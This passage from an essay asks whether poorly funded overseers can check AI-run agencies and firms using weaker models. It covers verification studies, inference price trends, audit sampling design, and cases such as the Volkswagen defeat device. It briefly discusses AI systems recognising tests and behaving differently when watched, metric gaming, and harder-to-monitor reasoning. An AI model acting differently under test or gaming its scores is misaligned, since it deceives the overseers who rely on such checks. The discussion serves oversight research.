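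A sensible precaution is to have the volunteer decide the case before seeing the agency's decision. Recchia and colleagues cite this kind of delay as a proposed remedy for confirmation bias, but they didn't test it. Their participants were not experts and used models from 2023, so the percentages may not apply to caseworkers with today's tools. The bias could be worse with current models, since people have more reason to trust them.

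Recchia and colleagues also question two hopeful results. In a 2022 experiment, people with a chatbot outperformed both people alone and the chatbot alone. A new analysis of the data suggests that participants mostly used their own answers when they knew them and believed the chatbot on the rest, so their advantage would shrink as models learned more. In the debate experiments by Engels and colleagues, the better judges may have known more of the answers without being better at judging arguments.

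This is less discouraging for civic work than for the supervision of AI in general, because citizens often have information that isn't available to the stronger model. A claimant knows what her employer paid her in March, and if nobody recorded it, a better model won't give the agency that information. An overseer who interviews a few claimants therefore has an advantage even with a weaker model.

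A model that can do a task may not be able to check someone else's attempt at it. Sinha and colleagues (2025) gave models computer programs with subtle mistakes and asked for an input on which each program would fail. The models often couldn't find one, even for problems they could solve from scratch. A charity whose model drafts good appeals should therefore test separately whether it can also spot the weak point in an insurer's reply.

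### Work with no agreed answer

Nobody can check a government department's plan to reduce homelessness by recomputing it, and the results may take years to appear. The closest experiments are on research proposals, which reviewers also have to judge before anyone knows whether the ideas work.

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced AI safety researchers to score proposals written by AI. The researchers discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. The test kept only 92 pairs of proposals, those where the researchers were confident and the two proposals' scores differed by at least two points out of five. Even so, Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would prefer the same proposal only 77% of the time.

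The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs, about nine more pairs than expected from guessing. Nearly all the other models scored too close to 50% for so small a test to distinguish them from guessing. These included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, which were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents. Paying for a frontier model therefore seems to help little with this kind of task.

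Models may put too much weight on how neatly a proposal answers the question. Fable 5 got 69% of the pairs right when the two proposals answered different questions, so it must have done much worse when both answered the same one. In the Colombian legal test, too, how directly an answer was stated was almost unrelated to whether it was correct.

Good presentation can also hide a weak plan. In *IdeaTaste* (2026), experts compared AI proposals with real research papers without knowing which were which. The AI proposals came closest to the papers in presentation and were furthest behind in expected chance of success. A reader who judges a department's plan mainly by how professional it looks could easily make the wrong choice.

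The wording of the request matters as well. In another 2026 test, 12 frontier models reviewed machine-learning proposals and on average accepted 74% of the unsound ones. A harsher prompt reduced this to about 20%, but the models then recognised only 36% of the sound ones. A journalist may therefore get opposite answers by asking whether a department's plan is sound and asking what is wrong with it. Before relying on either answer, the journalist could try the same request on a few old plans known to have succeeded or failed.

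Work is easier to judge when its result is a number. The LessWrong post *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) argues that people can give tasks with an easily verified score even to AI they don't trust, but that somebody still has to decide which scores are worth improving. A call centre can reduce its average waiting time by hanging up on difficult callers, and an overseer who checks only the waiting time will report an improvement.

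A small model can have the advantage of staying the same when used as a judge. *aipsy-judge* (2026) used three commercial models to score 3,000 chatbot messages for psychological safety, and argues for a judge that runs locally and never changes version. Companies update and withdraw their models, so an overseer who used a commercial model for two yearly audits couldn't be sure whether a change in the results came from the agency or the judge. A consistent judge can still be inaccurate, and the researchers refuse to draw conclusions about the chatbots until people have validated the scores.

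### What makes an institution's conduct checkable

An institution that uses AI may explain its decisions by citing the model's reasoning, but *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, warns that the reasoning of strong models is becoming harder to monitor. It is usually more reliable for overseers to check what the institution did against a written rule.

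An agency can write a rule down and still keep some discretion. For missed appointments, it could list illness, caring duties and transport problems as good causes, and require caseworkers to record what they found on each. A small model could then search the records for claimants with the same findings but different results. It couldn't determine which result was right, but the agency would have a specific difference to explain. People would still have to judge whether the rule itself is fair, because an agency can apply an unfair rule consistently.

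Records have to be complete as well as accurate. A Lean proof contains every step, but a benefits file may have no record of the phone call in which a claimant reported losing her job. Agencies can also edit files after a complaint. One safeguard is a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from a file's contents. If anyone alters a single character, the code changes. Sutherland used one to confirm that a file in his checks was identical to a published copy. An agency could send a court the fingerprint of each decision on the day it makes it, and an auditor could later use free software to detect any changes.

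A fingerprint doesn't show that the record was true in the first place. To check that, the auditor needs a source outside the agency, such as an employer's payroll or the claimants themselves. Calling 20 of the 150 people in a sample would take a day or two and might reveal a problem that no analysis of the files could.

Random selection works only if the agency can't influence it. Suppose 200 of an agency's 10,000 awards are wrong, and the agency removes 160 of them before the auditor draws a sample of 150. The chance of finding an error falls from 95% to less than half. To prevent this, the agency should first publish a numbered list of all its decisions, without names. The auditor should then choose from the list using numbers nobody could have predicted, such as public lottery results. If the agency knew the numbers in advance, it could handle only those cases carefully.

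The list also has to include applications that never reached a decision, or the agency could improve its record by discouraging people from applying. If the agency can't produce a file the auditor selected, the auditor should count it as an error. Otherwise the agency would benefit from losing the files that made it look worst.

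## Do cheap computation and longer reasoning make up for a smaller model?

A charity that can check answers cheaply can let a weak model try the same task many times and keep an answer that passes. Whether the charity can afford this depends on the price of computation, which has fallen very quickly for some kinds of work.

### How fast prices have fallen

AI companies usually charge by the token, a piece of text about as long as a short word. The price per token doesn't reliably show what a job will cost, because one model may use ten times as many tokens as another on the same question. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) therefore tracks the lowest cost of reaching a given score at different dates. On five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games such as chess, that cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year.

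In January 2025, for example, an OpenAI reasoning model could answer 75% of a set of graduate-level science questions correctly at about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, the company's GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 a question. The price fell more than 80-fold a year, far faster than the average.

How fast costs fall depends on the task and on how new the ability is. Costs fell 16- to 19-fold a year in mathematics but only 7- to 10-fold in games. They fell 75-fold a year when models had just reached a given score, but 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge extra for a new ability before competitors catch up. The steepest price falls are therefore probably over for routine jobs that a 2023 model could already do.

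Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found that costs fell more slowly overall, by 5- to 10-fold a year between April 2024 and November 2025. They calculated cost by multiplying the tokens each model used on a test by the lowest available price per token. On the science questions, the cost of reaching the highest band of scores fell 31-fold a year, while the cost of reaching the lowest band fell only 1.7-fold. They had too little data on software tasks to rule out the possibility that costs there did not fall.

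Broader price indices show much smaller falls. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) combined 21,024 list prices with an estimate of each model's ability. It found that the price per token for a given level of ability fell by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, with no decline in the last six months of that period. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) estimated that prices fell by about 70% a year on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to many companies' models.

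| Study | What it measures | Price divided each year by |
|---|---|---|
| Roodman and Bye | Cheapest way to reach a fixed score | 13 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of a fixed score, among the best-value models | 5 to 10 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Quality-adjusted price on one marketplace | about 3.3 |
| Zhu | Quality-adjusted list price per token | about 1.7 |

The top two rows follow only the best bargains, while Zhu's index covers the whole market. The larger figures are more relevant to a charity, which can choose the best bargain, but only if it keeps changing models. Zhu found that existing models' prices fell by only about 7% a year. Nearly all the savings came from new models that offered more ability at a similar price, and a charity has to test each new model before trusting it with claimants' cases.

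The larger figures may also overstate the savings on casework. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) notes that small models trained to imitate larger ones tend to do better on benchmarks than their general ability would suggest. Zhu couldn't establish that the price per completed task had fallen, although the token counts for that part of the study came from a single measurement in mid-2026.

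### The best current answer can cost more

The best available answer can become more expensive even as last year's level of ability gets cheaper. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the leading model on their tests rose 3- to 18-fold a year. If the price of computation falls to a tenth but a slightly better score takes 100 times as much computation, the better score costs ten times what the old one did.

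The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that longer reasoning creates a lasting cost, because a company can spread the cost of training over all its customers but pays for reasoning every time somebody asks a question. Epoch AI replies that the cost of any particular task falls over time. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million tokens to score 27% on a set of very hard mathematics problems. By December, GPT-5.2 needed 5 million for the same score, at about a third of the cost.

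The newest capabilities are still expensive. *AI's two player era ends as model prices collapse* (Dawan Africa, July 2026) reported Artificial Analysis figures of close to $3 a task for Claude Fable 5 and 25 to 30 cents for two rivals with nearly the same scores. According to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price*, the price ratio between OpenAI's most expensive and cheapest models rose from 5 to 25 in a single announcement.

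If costs keep falling 5- to 13-fold a year, an answer that costs $3 today might cost between 23 and 60 cents a year from now. That helps a charity that can wait, but a tenant with a hearing next week has to pay the full price or use a weaker model.

### Longer reasoning and repeated attempts

Test-time compute is the computation a model uses while answering, rather than during training. Letting the model reason for longer is one way to use more of it. A chart that OpenAI published for its o1 model shows accuracy on a mathematics competition rising from about 20% to 80% as computation per answer increased 100-fold. Each tenfold increase therefore added roughly 30 percentage points, so the second 30 points took about ten times as much extra computation as the first.

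The other way is to have the model make many separate attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the formula for an auditor's chance of finding an error also gives the chance of at least one success in *n* independent attempts:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

A model that succeeds 20% of the time has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries. But most of the ten answers will be wrong, so the user needs a verifier, which is a program, model or person that judges whether an answer is right. Ordinary software can check that the figures on a benefits form add up, but it can't determine which of ten appeal letters will convince a reviewer.

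An imperfect verifier limits the benefit. Suppose it accepts every right answer and one in ten wrong answers, and the user stops at the first answer it accepts. The last column of the table shows how often that answer is right.

| Success rate of one attempt | At least one success in ten | First accepted answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.9% | 91% |
| 20% | 89% | 71% |
| 5% | 40% | 34% |
| 1% | 10% | 9% |

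More attempts make it more likely that the verifier accepts an answer, but they don't raise the figures in the last column. To raise those, the charity needs a stricter verifier or a better model. If the verifier accepted only one in a hundred wrong answers, the 71% would rise to 96%.

Without a verifier, a user can still run a model several times and take the most common answer. This works if the model is right more often than it makes any particular mistake. Suppose a tool decides whether a claimant qualifies for a benefit and is right 60% of the time. A majority of 11 independent attempts is right 75% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98%. If the tool is right only 40% of the time, the same votes are right 25% and 2% of the time, so voting makes its answers less accurate while making them look more certain. Using different models doesn't always help, because they can share a mistake,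 as the 15 models in the Colombian legal test often did.

All these calculations assume that attempts are independent and that every task is equally hard. A 20% average could mean that a model always succeeds on a fifth of its tasks and never on the rest, in which case ten attempts would still solve only 20% of the tasks. If it succeeds 40% of the time on half the tasks and never on the other half, ten attempts solve about 50%, rather than 89%. A charity can find out which case applies by running its tool ten times on each of a few dozen old files whose answers it knows.

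### Small models against larger ones

If an expensive model costs 25 times as much per token as a cheap one, and both use the same number of tokens per answer, one answer from the expensive model costs as much as 25 from the cheap one. With 25 independent attempts and a perfect verifier, a cheap model that is right 6% of the time would match an expensive one that is right 80% of the time. But if a volunteer has to check the answers and needs ten minutes for each, checking all 25 takes more than four hours.

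According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a 2024 study by Snell and colleagues showed that smaller models could outperform larger ones on difficult reasoning tasks if they used extra computation well. Such gains, according to the survey, depend on the task and on the method of searching for and checking answers.

Researchers disagree about whether the smallest models benefit. *On Test-Time Scaling for Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested models that read images as well as text, which a charity might use for photographs of payslips. Models with 2 to 8 billion parameters gained the most from extra computation, and some overtook larger models. Earlier studies of text-only models had found that small ones didn't benefit, and another team had reported failures with a small image-reading model. A model may need some minimum ability to benefit from extra computation, which would explain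 both results, since the small models that succeeded were already fairly capable.

Developers could also design models with repeated attempts in mind. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) calculated how to divide a fixed budget between training a model and running it many times. The best choice was a much smaller model trained on more text than the usual rule recommends, and this remained true after fine-tuning. But the calculation counts a question as solved if any attempt is right, even if the user can't tell which one, so the advantage may disappear on work that is hard to check.

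Extra computation also helps only up to a point. *Parcae* (2026) studied very small models that run text through the same layers several times. It trained them with an average of 2 to 12 passes and tested them with up to 24. The gains levelled off near the number of passes used in training. Repeating passes isn't the same as writing out longer reasoning, but Epoch AI describes a similar limit for ordinary models, which can't do some tasks without more training, however much test-time compute they use.

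The image study's comparison also favoured small models, because it gave extra computation only to them. That is reasonable for a charity deciding how to spend a fixed budget, but an insurer or letting company can give its larger model more time to reason too.

### What it costs to summarise 10,000 responses

Suppose a council receives 10,000 consultation responses averaging about 225 words, or 300 tokens. A model reads each response along with 700 tokens of instructions, reasons for 1,000 tokens, and writes a 100-token label stating the person's position and main argument. It then reads all the labels and writes a summary.

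OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% on 30 July 2026, to $0.20 per million input tokens, according to the newsletter Roko's Basilisk. PYMNTS reported that the price ratio between OpenAI's most expensive and cheapest models rose from 5 to 1 to 25 to 1. An 80% cut to the cheapest model would produce exactly that change, so the most expensive model probably cost about $5 per million input tokens at the time. Reasoning counts as output, which costs 3.74 times as much per token as input on average, according to *AI inference pricing is more volatile than most people realize*, a forum post about a price index covering 44 vendors.

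| Step | Tokens | Cheapest model | Most expensive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read responses and instructions | 10 million | $2.00 | $50.00 |
| Reason about each response | 10 million | $7.48 | $187.00 |
| Write the labels | 1 million | $0.75 | $18.70 |
| Read the labels for the summary | 1 million | $0.20 | $5.00 |
| Total | 22 million | $10.43 | $260.70 |

These are estimates at summer prices, and the few thousand tokens of the summary add almost nothing to the cost. Luna stands in for a small model, although OpenAI hasn't published its size. A small model on the council's own computer would have no fee per token, but it would take a week at a minute per response.

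For a single consultation, $260 is not much. Having a staff member paid $25 an hour check 300 labels, at two minutes each, costs $250, nearly as much as the expensive model. In the test on food-benefit comments, the two models near the frontier identified people's main arguments better than the two older ones, so the council may as well pay for the better model. The saving matters much more to a watchdog that reads 10,000 documents a day. It would pay about $95,000 a year for the expensive model and $3,800 for the cheap one, and the difference could pay for a researcher.

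Staff time also limits how far the total cost can fall. A commenter on Roodman and Bye's article argues that the price of finished work will fall much more slowly than 13-fold a year because it includes retries, checking and a person's approval. Even if the council's model were free, the check would still cost $250.

### When the opponent pays the lower price too

For a cooperative task such as translation, a charity only needs to afford a model that is good enough. Buyers on OpenRouter seem to choose models this way. Zhang and colleagues found that a typical frontier model's share of programming work halves in about nine weeks as stronger rivals come out, but its share of translation work doesn't decline. Habit may explain part of this, but we would also expect it if translation were close to saturation.

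In a dispute, the opponent can buy the cheaper computation too. Suppose a tenants' group has $100 to spend on AI and its landlord has $10,000. If prices fall by 90%, each side can buy ten times as much computation, and the landlord can still buy 100 times as much as the tenants. The tenants' chance of winning stays the same if the outcome depends on the ratio of the two sides' efforts, but it falls if the outcome depends on the difference, because the difference has grown tenfold.

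The landlord might spend less once its model is good enough, but companies often respond to useful AI by buying more of it. IMD's *AI keeps getting cheaper, your bill keeps going up* reports that Uber used up its 2026 AI budget in four months after 5,000 engineers adopted a coding tool. Large buyers may also pay lower prices. Zhu notes that bulk discounts and private agreements can bring prices below the published ones, and a tenants' group is unlikely to get either.

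Cheap computation can still help the weaker side when a fixed cost used to keep that side out. Suppose a patient has a 40% chance of overturning a $400 bill, so an appeal is worth $160 on average. If a lawyer charges $300 to write it, the patient is better off paying the bill, and the insurer wins without having to argue. If a tool writes the appeal for $1, filing is worthwhile unless the patient values the time it takes at more than $159. Even if the insurer bought a better model and cut the chance of success to 10%, the appeal would still be worth $40 on average. The patient would be worse off than against the old model, but better off than without the tool.

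Sending a large volume of text can also give one side an advantage when only that side has automated. At Luna's price, writing 10,000 objections of about 750 words each would cost roughly $7.50. If an agency's staff needed 20 minutes for each, they would spend more than 3,300 hours on them, nearly two years' work for one person. The agency might drop a minor rule to avoid the work. But a company could just as cheaply flood the agency with letters from invented residents. The agency could have its own model sort the letters at very little cost, but until it did, a claimant with an urgent case would have to wait behind thousands of automated objections.

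## How have poorly funded watchdogs fared against stronger opponents?

If a landlord can always buy 100 times as much computation as its tenants can, the tenants need another way to win. Watchdogs faced richer or faster opponents long before language models existed, and some did well.

### A university team against Volkswagen

In late 2012, the International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, wanted to show European regulators that diesel cars could meet strict limits on nitrogen oxides, which can worsen asthma. The United States already had strict limits, so the group hired a team at West Virginia University to test diesel cars sold there. The team's own account, *The VW Story and Its Impact on Future In-use Emissions Compliance* (Carder, Besch and colleagues, 2016), reports that the team proposed a budget of about $193,662 and received about $69,387. CarAdvice's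 *How a university team revealed Volkswagen’s emissions testing defeat device in 2014* repeats a lower Reuters figure of about $50,000. Both funding figures probably understate the real cost, because the team had long experience with diesel engines and used a state laboratory for part of the work.

In spring 2013, the team fitted a portable analyser to each of three cars and sampled their exhaust on motorways, hills and city streets in California. The table compares the road nitrogen oxide results in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) with those from the laboratory.

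| Car | Official test in the laboratory | On the road |
|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen Jetta | half the limit | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| Volkswagen Passat | just over a third of the limit | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| BMW | no result | within the limit, except about 10 times on a hilly route |

The cars' software caused the excess emissions. In the official test, a car runs on rollers and follows a published pattern of speeds. According to the statement of facts that Volkswagen agreed with the Justice Department, its engineers programmed the cars to recognise this pattern and reduce the pollution controls at all other times. The university team found the excess without knowing about the software, because they drove the cars on ordinary roads, where the speeds did not match the test pattern. Their analyser only had to be accurate enough to detect an enormous difference, and they confirmed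 that it was by running it alongside the laboratory's equipment.

After the results came out in March 2014, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the California Air Resources Board (CARB) ran their own tests and asked Volkswagen increasingly detailed questions. Instead of confessing, Volkswagen's employees blamed driving patterns and technical faults. The company also gave existing cars a software update, supposedly an improvement, that made them better at detecting tests by checking whether anyone was turning the steering wheel, which nobody does when a car is on rollers.

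The regulators then threatened not to approve Volkswagen's 2016 models, which it couldn't legally sell in the United States without their certificates. This threat probably forced a resolution, but at a meeting in August 2015 the company's managers still approved a script for hiding the software. The regulators learned of the software because an employee disobeyed, and Volkswagen formally admitted the cheating two weeks later.

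The same power achieved much less when CARB relied on the company's word. In January 2015, it refused to approve a group of cars with larger engines until Audi, a Volkswagen subsidiary, confirmed that these cars didn't have the same problem. Audi employees falsely confirmed this on 24 March, and CARB approved the cars the next day. The EPA didn't accuse the company of cheating with these engines until November.

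The settlements and penalties listed in the Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion* total about $20 billion. Few watchdogs have achieved so much with $69,387, but the result came late and depended partly on luck. Volkswagen had sold about 590,000 of the cars since the 2009 model year, and the regulators' routine checks had missed the problem. The group that paid for the study had hoped to show that American diesel cars were clean.

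### People who go to court once

The university team had to win only one contest. A letting company may be in court every week, while most of its tenants will go there once in their lives. Galanter argued in *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (1974) that this difference helps explain who benefits from the legal system. He called parties like the tenant one-shotters and parties like the company repeat players. A repeat player has specialists ready, knows the court's staff and can rewrite its contracts after each dispute. It can also accept a loss in one case if its approach works over hundreds.

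Repeat players can also try to change the rules. Suppose a customer sues a bank over a $30 fee that the bank charges 500,000 times a year. The customer stands to gain $30, but the bank could lose $15 million a year if a court rules the fee illegal. The bank can refund a customer with a strong case, so that no court rules on it, then fight one with a weak case and get a favourable precedent. Epp's *The Two Motifs of "Why the 'Haves' Come Out Ahead"* distinguishes this ability to shape the rules from the simpler advantage of having more resources. A frontier model could help the customer write a better argument, but that may only make the bank settle sooner.

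Galanter described his claims as speculative, and later evidence is mixed. In *Do the "Haves" Come Out Ahead?*, Wheeler, Cartwright and colleagues (1987) studied a century of decisions by 16 state supreme courts and found that the stronger side had an advantage of only about five percentage points. Songer, Sheehan and Haire (1999) found that stronger parties also did better in federal appeals courts between 1925 and 1988. But Sheehan, Mishler and Songer (1992) found little sign that resources mattered in the US Supreme Court once they took the judges' ideology into account.

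Win rates are an imperfect test of the theory because repeat players choose which cases to settle. A bank that settled every case it expected to lose would win nearly all the others, even if the judges were perfectly fair. Appeals are also a small and unusual share of disputes. Inequality may be greater in eviction courts, where many tenants never respond. In the New York trial described earlier, tenants without lawyers were more than twice as likely to have judgements against them.

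*A Classic at 25*, a later commentary, objects more broadly that success in court has relatively little to do with why powerful groups do well in society. A bank that writes its own contracts may benefit from them for years without suing anybody. If so, a tool that helps customers win lawsuits would leave much of the bank's power untouched.

One remedy Galanter proposed was to organise one-shotters into a group that could act as a repeat player. Advicenow's *Why the "haves" come out ahead* treats whether coordinated action could bring reform as one of the essay's main questions. A tenants' union can keep records of what a landlord conceded last time and choose a strong case to take to court. A charity's AI tool could do part of this by recording which arguments worked against which insurer. Even with a modest model, each new claimant would then benefit from earlier appeals, although the charity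 would need people's permission to use their cases.

### Microsoft and the tax agency

A government agency can be the weaker side too, even though it has far more money and legal power than a tenants' union. ProPublica's *The IRS Decided to Get Tough Against Microsoft. Microsoft Got Tougher* describes an audit by the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS). Microsoft had sold valuable software rights to a subsidiary that had an 85-person factory in Puerto Rico and paid almost no tax there. The IRS calculated that this moved at least $39 billion of profit out of reach of the 35% US tax rate, so nearly $14 billion in tax was at stake.

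The IRS began examining the deal in about 2007, then withdrew its first findings in 2012 because a new team thought the findings accepted too many of Microsoft's figures. That team had about 60 people to examine deals of this kind across all large companies. The agency hired an outside law firm on a $2.2 million contract. A senior senator questioned this use of the agency's limited resources, though the contract was tiny compared with the tax in dispute.

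Microsoft could draw on a large accounting firm, at least two sets of outside lawyers and a coalition of businesses with its own lobbyists, though ProPublica doesn't say how much the company itself spent. Microsoft gave the IRS more than a million pages of documents. The official leading the audit said many were irrelevant and others he had requested were missing.

A language model would now help with the first of these problems. At 500 tokens a page, a million pages contain 500 million tokens. Reading them once would cost about $100 at the summer price of OpenAI's cheapest model, or roughly $2,500 with its most expensive one, not including the cost of any reasoning. The agency would still have needed a court order, because a model can't read documents that a company hasn't handed over.

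The IRS partly won in court, where a judge upheld its demand for more evidence and its use of outside lawyers. Microsoft's allies then turned to Congress. In 2019, a new law barred the agency from having outside lawyers question witnesses under oath and made two of its other powers harder to use. Galanter had this kind of rule change in mind, and a better argument in the audit couldn't have prevented it.

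The audit eventually led the IRS to tell Microsoft in 2023 that it owed another $28.9 billion for the years 2004 to 2013, plus penalties and interest, according to a financial filing by the company (Microsoft, 2026). Microsoft was still contesting this in March 2026. According to a government report cited by ProPublica, the IRS appeals office reduced the tax in such cases by 81% on average. A reduction of that size would leave about $5.5 billion, though this case may not follow the average.

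### What budget cuts did to audits

Most companies never face an audit like Microsoft's, and budget cuts have made one less likely. CFO Brew's *‘Screaming into the void’* (2025) reports that the IRS lost 22% of its staff between 2010 and 2019, and that the number of audits fell by 58%. In 2010, the agency audited nearly 98% of companies with more than $20 billion in assets, but by 2019 it audited about half.

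A lower audit rate can make an aggressive tax scheme worth trying. Suppose a scheme saves a company $100 million, and every audit recovers the full amount plus a 20% penalty. With a 98% chance of an audit, the company loses $17.6 million on average. With a 50% chance, it gains $40 million. The auditors are equally skilled in both cases, so giving them a better model wouldn't change the result unless they could also do more audits.

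The IRS faced further cuts in 2025. The Fiscal Times' *IRS Audit Revenue Drops 35% Following Trump’s Staffing Cuts* (2026) reports that audit revenue fell from roughly $10 billion to $6.5 billion in one fiscal year, as the agency lost about 27% of its examination and collection staff. Audits of partnerships, a common structure for wealthy investors, fell by 76% between 2023 and 2025, according to NPR's *The IRS slashed its staff. One result?* (2026). The office that audits billionaires lost 38% of its staff, and ICIJ's *IRS criminal referrals against big corporations and ultrawealthy plummeted* (2026) describes how this disrupted existing cases.

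The staff losses may not explain all of the fall in audit revenue, because audits take years and their results vary. Total enforcement revenue fell by only 5%, since most of it comes from unpaid bills rather than audits. Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Tax enforcement weakened after Trump job cuts, IRS data shows* also reports the Treasury's claim that enforcement revenue rose by 12% early in the following fiscal year.

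The agency's chief executive argues that technology now helps it choose audits better. Morgan Lewis' *Corporate audits remain high impact despite lower audit counts* (2026) offers some support. Audits of the largest companies led to an average of about $30.6 million in recommended extra tax in 2025, up from $13.6 million in 2020. But the average was $89.6 million in 2023, so a few enormous cases may matter more than the method of selection. Even with better selection, someone still has to audit the chosen companies.

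### Spam filters that kept learning

Spammers can change their messages much faster than a carmaker or tax department can change its methods. In August 2002, the programmer Paul Graham published *A Plan for Spam*, which proposed a filter simple enough for an ordinary computer. It counted how often each word appeared in about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 wanted ones, and used the counts to estimate the probability that a message containing the word was spam. If two words have probabilities *a* and *b*, the filter combines them as

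*ab* / (*ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)).

Suppose "mortgage" has a spam probability of 0.9 and "click" 0.8. Together they give 0.97, above Graham's limit of 0.9, so the filter blocks the message. Graham reported that the filter missed fewer than five in 1,000 spam messages and blocked no wanted mail. But he had tested it on his own mail, before spammers had reason to respond to it.

Spammers could respond by adding innocent words. If a message also contains a word with a probability of 0.1, the combined figure in this example falls to 0.80 and the message gets through. Lowd and Meek (2005) tested the tactic in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*. Adding 150 words or fewer got half the blocked messages past two kinds of filter. When the attacker could send test messages and see which ones the filter blocked, 30 words were enough.

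A filter that never changed would therefore have failed. Filters kept working because their owners retrained them on new messages and shared what they learned. Suppose a spammer sends the same message to a million people, one recipient in 100 reports it immediately, and the provider blocks it after 50 reports. Only about 5,000 of the million people see the message. A private filter would have to recognise it without those reports. Smaller mail services can get similar protection from shared lists of suspicious senders, such as those run by Spamhaus, which tracks spammers.

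Large mail providers can also set conditions for anyone who wants to reach their users. Since February 2024, Gmail and Yahoo have required bulk senders to prove which domain their messages come from and to keep complaints low. Like CARB's certificates, these rules make the sender show that it qualifies. Google said in 2015 that spam made up less than 0.1% of the mail in an average Gmail inbox. This is the company's own figure, and it excludes spam that users didn't recognise.

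Spammers also had little money to spend on getting around each new filter. For *Spamalytics* (2008), Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues took control of part of a spam network and tracked nearly 350 million messages advertising a fake pharmacy. The messages led to 28 attempted purchases worth about $2,732, or roughly $8 per million messages. At that rate, even a small extra cost could make a campaign unprofitable. An insurer that saves thousands of dollars by refusing an operation can afford to spend much more.

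Spam filtering is only partly a victory for a weaker side. Volunteers and individual programmers did much of the early work, but some of the world's richest companies now do most of the filtering. Their filters also have less evidence when a fraudster writes a message for just one person, because nobody else receives a copy to report.

### What decided the four contests

| | Volkswagen | One-shotters in court | Large-company tax | Spam |
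|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent measurement | Strong | Depends on the case | Weak, since the company has the records | Strong |
| Legal power | Regulators could block sales | A judge can enforce a right | Strong on paper, but Congress limited it | Mail providers could refuse messages |
| Pooled resources | University, non-profit group and state laboratory | Rare without an organisation | A shrinking public budget | Reports from millions of users |
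| Opponent's speed | Months to years | Months to years | Years | Hours to days |
| Watchdog's equipment | Portable and good enough | Usually worse than the opponent's | Too few skilled people | Simple at first |
| Result | Win | Often a disadvantage of uncertain size | Undecided, with fewer audits | Mostly a win |

Independent measurement and power over the opponent seem to have mattered most, especially together. The university team had a measurement but couldn't make Volkswagen explain it. CARB had the power to refuse the larger engines but initially accepted Audi's false answer. In the tax case, the agency had to get its evidence from the company it was investigating, and had to fight in court to get more.

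Pooling reports mattered most when each person saw only a small part of what the opponent was doing. Thousands of reports of similar spam messages or unexplained bank fees can show a pattern, while a single report reveals little. Pooling was less important in the Volkswagen case because the emissions were so far over the limit that testing three cars was enough to reveal the problem.

Better equipment doesn't seem to have decided any of the four contests. Volkswagen had better laboratories than the university team, and early spam filters did little more than count words. This is only weak evidence for the sufficiency view, because the contests are well-known successes rather than a random sample, and they leave out any cheating that nobody detected. Some of that cheating may have gone undetected because the watchdogs' equipment wasn't good enough.

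### Opponents that adapt within hours

The Volkswagen method may work less well against an opponent that can change its system in an afternoon. The university team finished its tests in May 2013 and presented the results the following March. An insurer that updated its model every week would have released about 40 versions in that time, and could answer any criticism by pointing out that the tested version no longer existed. Volkswagen's managers approved the steering-wheel feature in April 2013, but the company had to install it in existing cars during maintenance, so the evidence remained in cars that people were driving.

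An AI system could also recognise a test more easily than a car could. If a charity sends an insurer 200 invented claims with similar wording, the insurer's software may identify them as a test and treat them more generously. Real claims, collected from many patients with their permission, would be harder to tell apart from the insurer's usual ones, much as the university's test drives in ordinary traffic resembled everyday driving.

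Approval before sale works well for cars because a manufacturer needs a new certificate each model year. An AI system that changes daily has no obvious equivalent, unless the law requires approval or at least a record of each change. Court rulings are slower still. By the time a judge finds an insurer's method of refusing claims unlawful, the insurer may have replaced it several times, though the ruling could still help people the method had already harmed.

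Spam filters can sometimes keep up with spammers who change tactics within hours. But a mail provider sees every message on arrival and may get complaints within minutes, while a charity that helps people appeal insurers' refusals sees only the cases brought to it and learns weeks or months later whether an appeal succeeded. Shared records could help the charity spot a treatment that an insurer keeps wrongly refusing, but they would probably arrive too late to show which wording works on the insurer's model before the model changes.

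## Does contesting an AI-run firm or agency require a frontier model?

People who hold the parity view expect more institutions to become like an insurer whose AI changes its refusals faster than a charity can learn from them. Their argument has four steps:

1. The institution's AI considers more options than a weaker system can, so it finds advantages that outsiders don't think to look for.
2. It changes its approach after each challenge.
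3. It acts before people have time to respond.
4. Outsiders can't follow how it reaches its decisions.

They conclude that a weaker tool will miss whatever matters most.

### Who makes the argument

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give a strong version of the last two steps in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They expect AI to do so much economic work that it becomes "far too fast, large and complex for humans to oversee". Firms that insisted on close human supervision would lose business to firms that didn't, and regulators would struggle to regulate systems they couldn't understand.

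This claim is about people overseeing AI. Under the parity view, people with a somewhat weaker AI would also fail, for the same reasons. Yet even a frontier model might not solve the problem that most worries Kulveit and colleagues. They argue that economies and states have served people fairly well because both needed people's work. A state funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to listen to its citizens, however good the citizens' models were.

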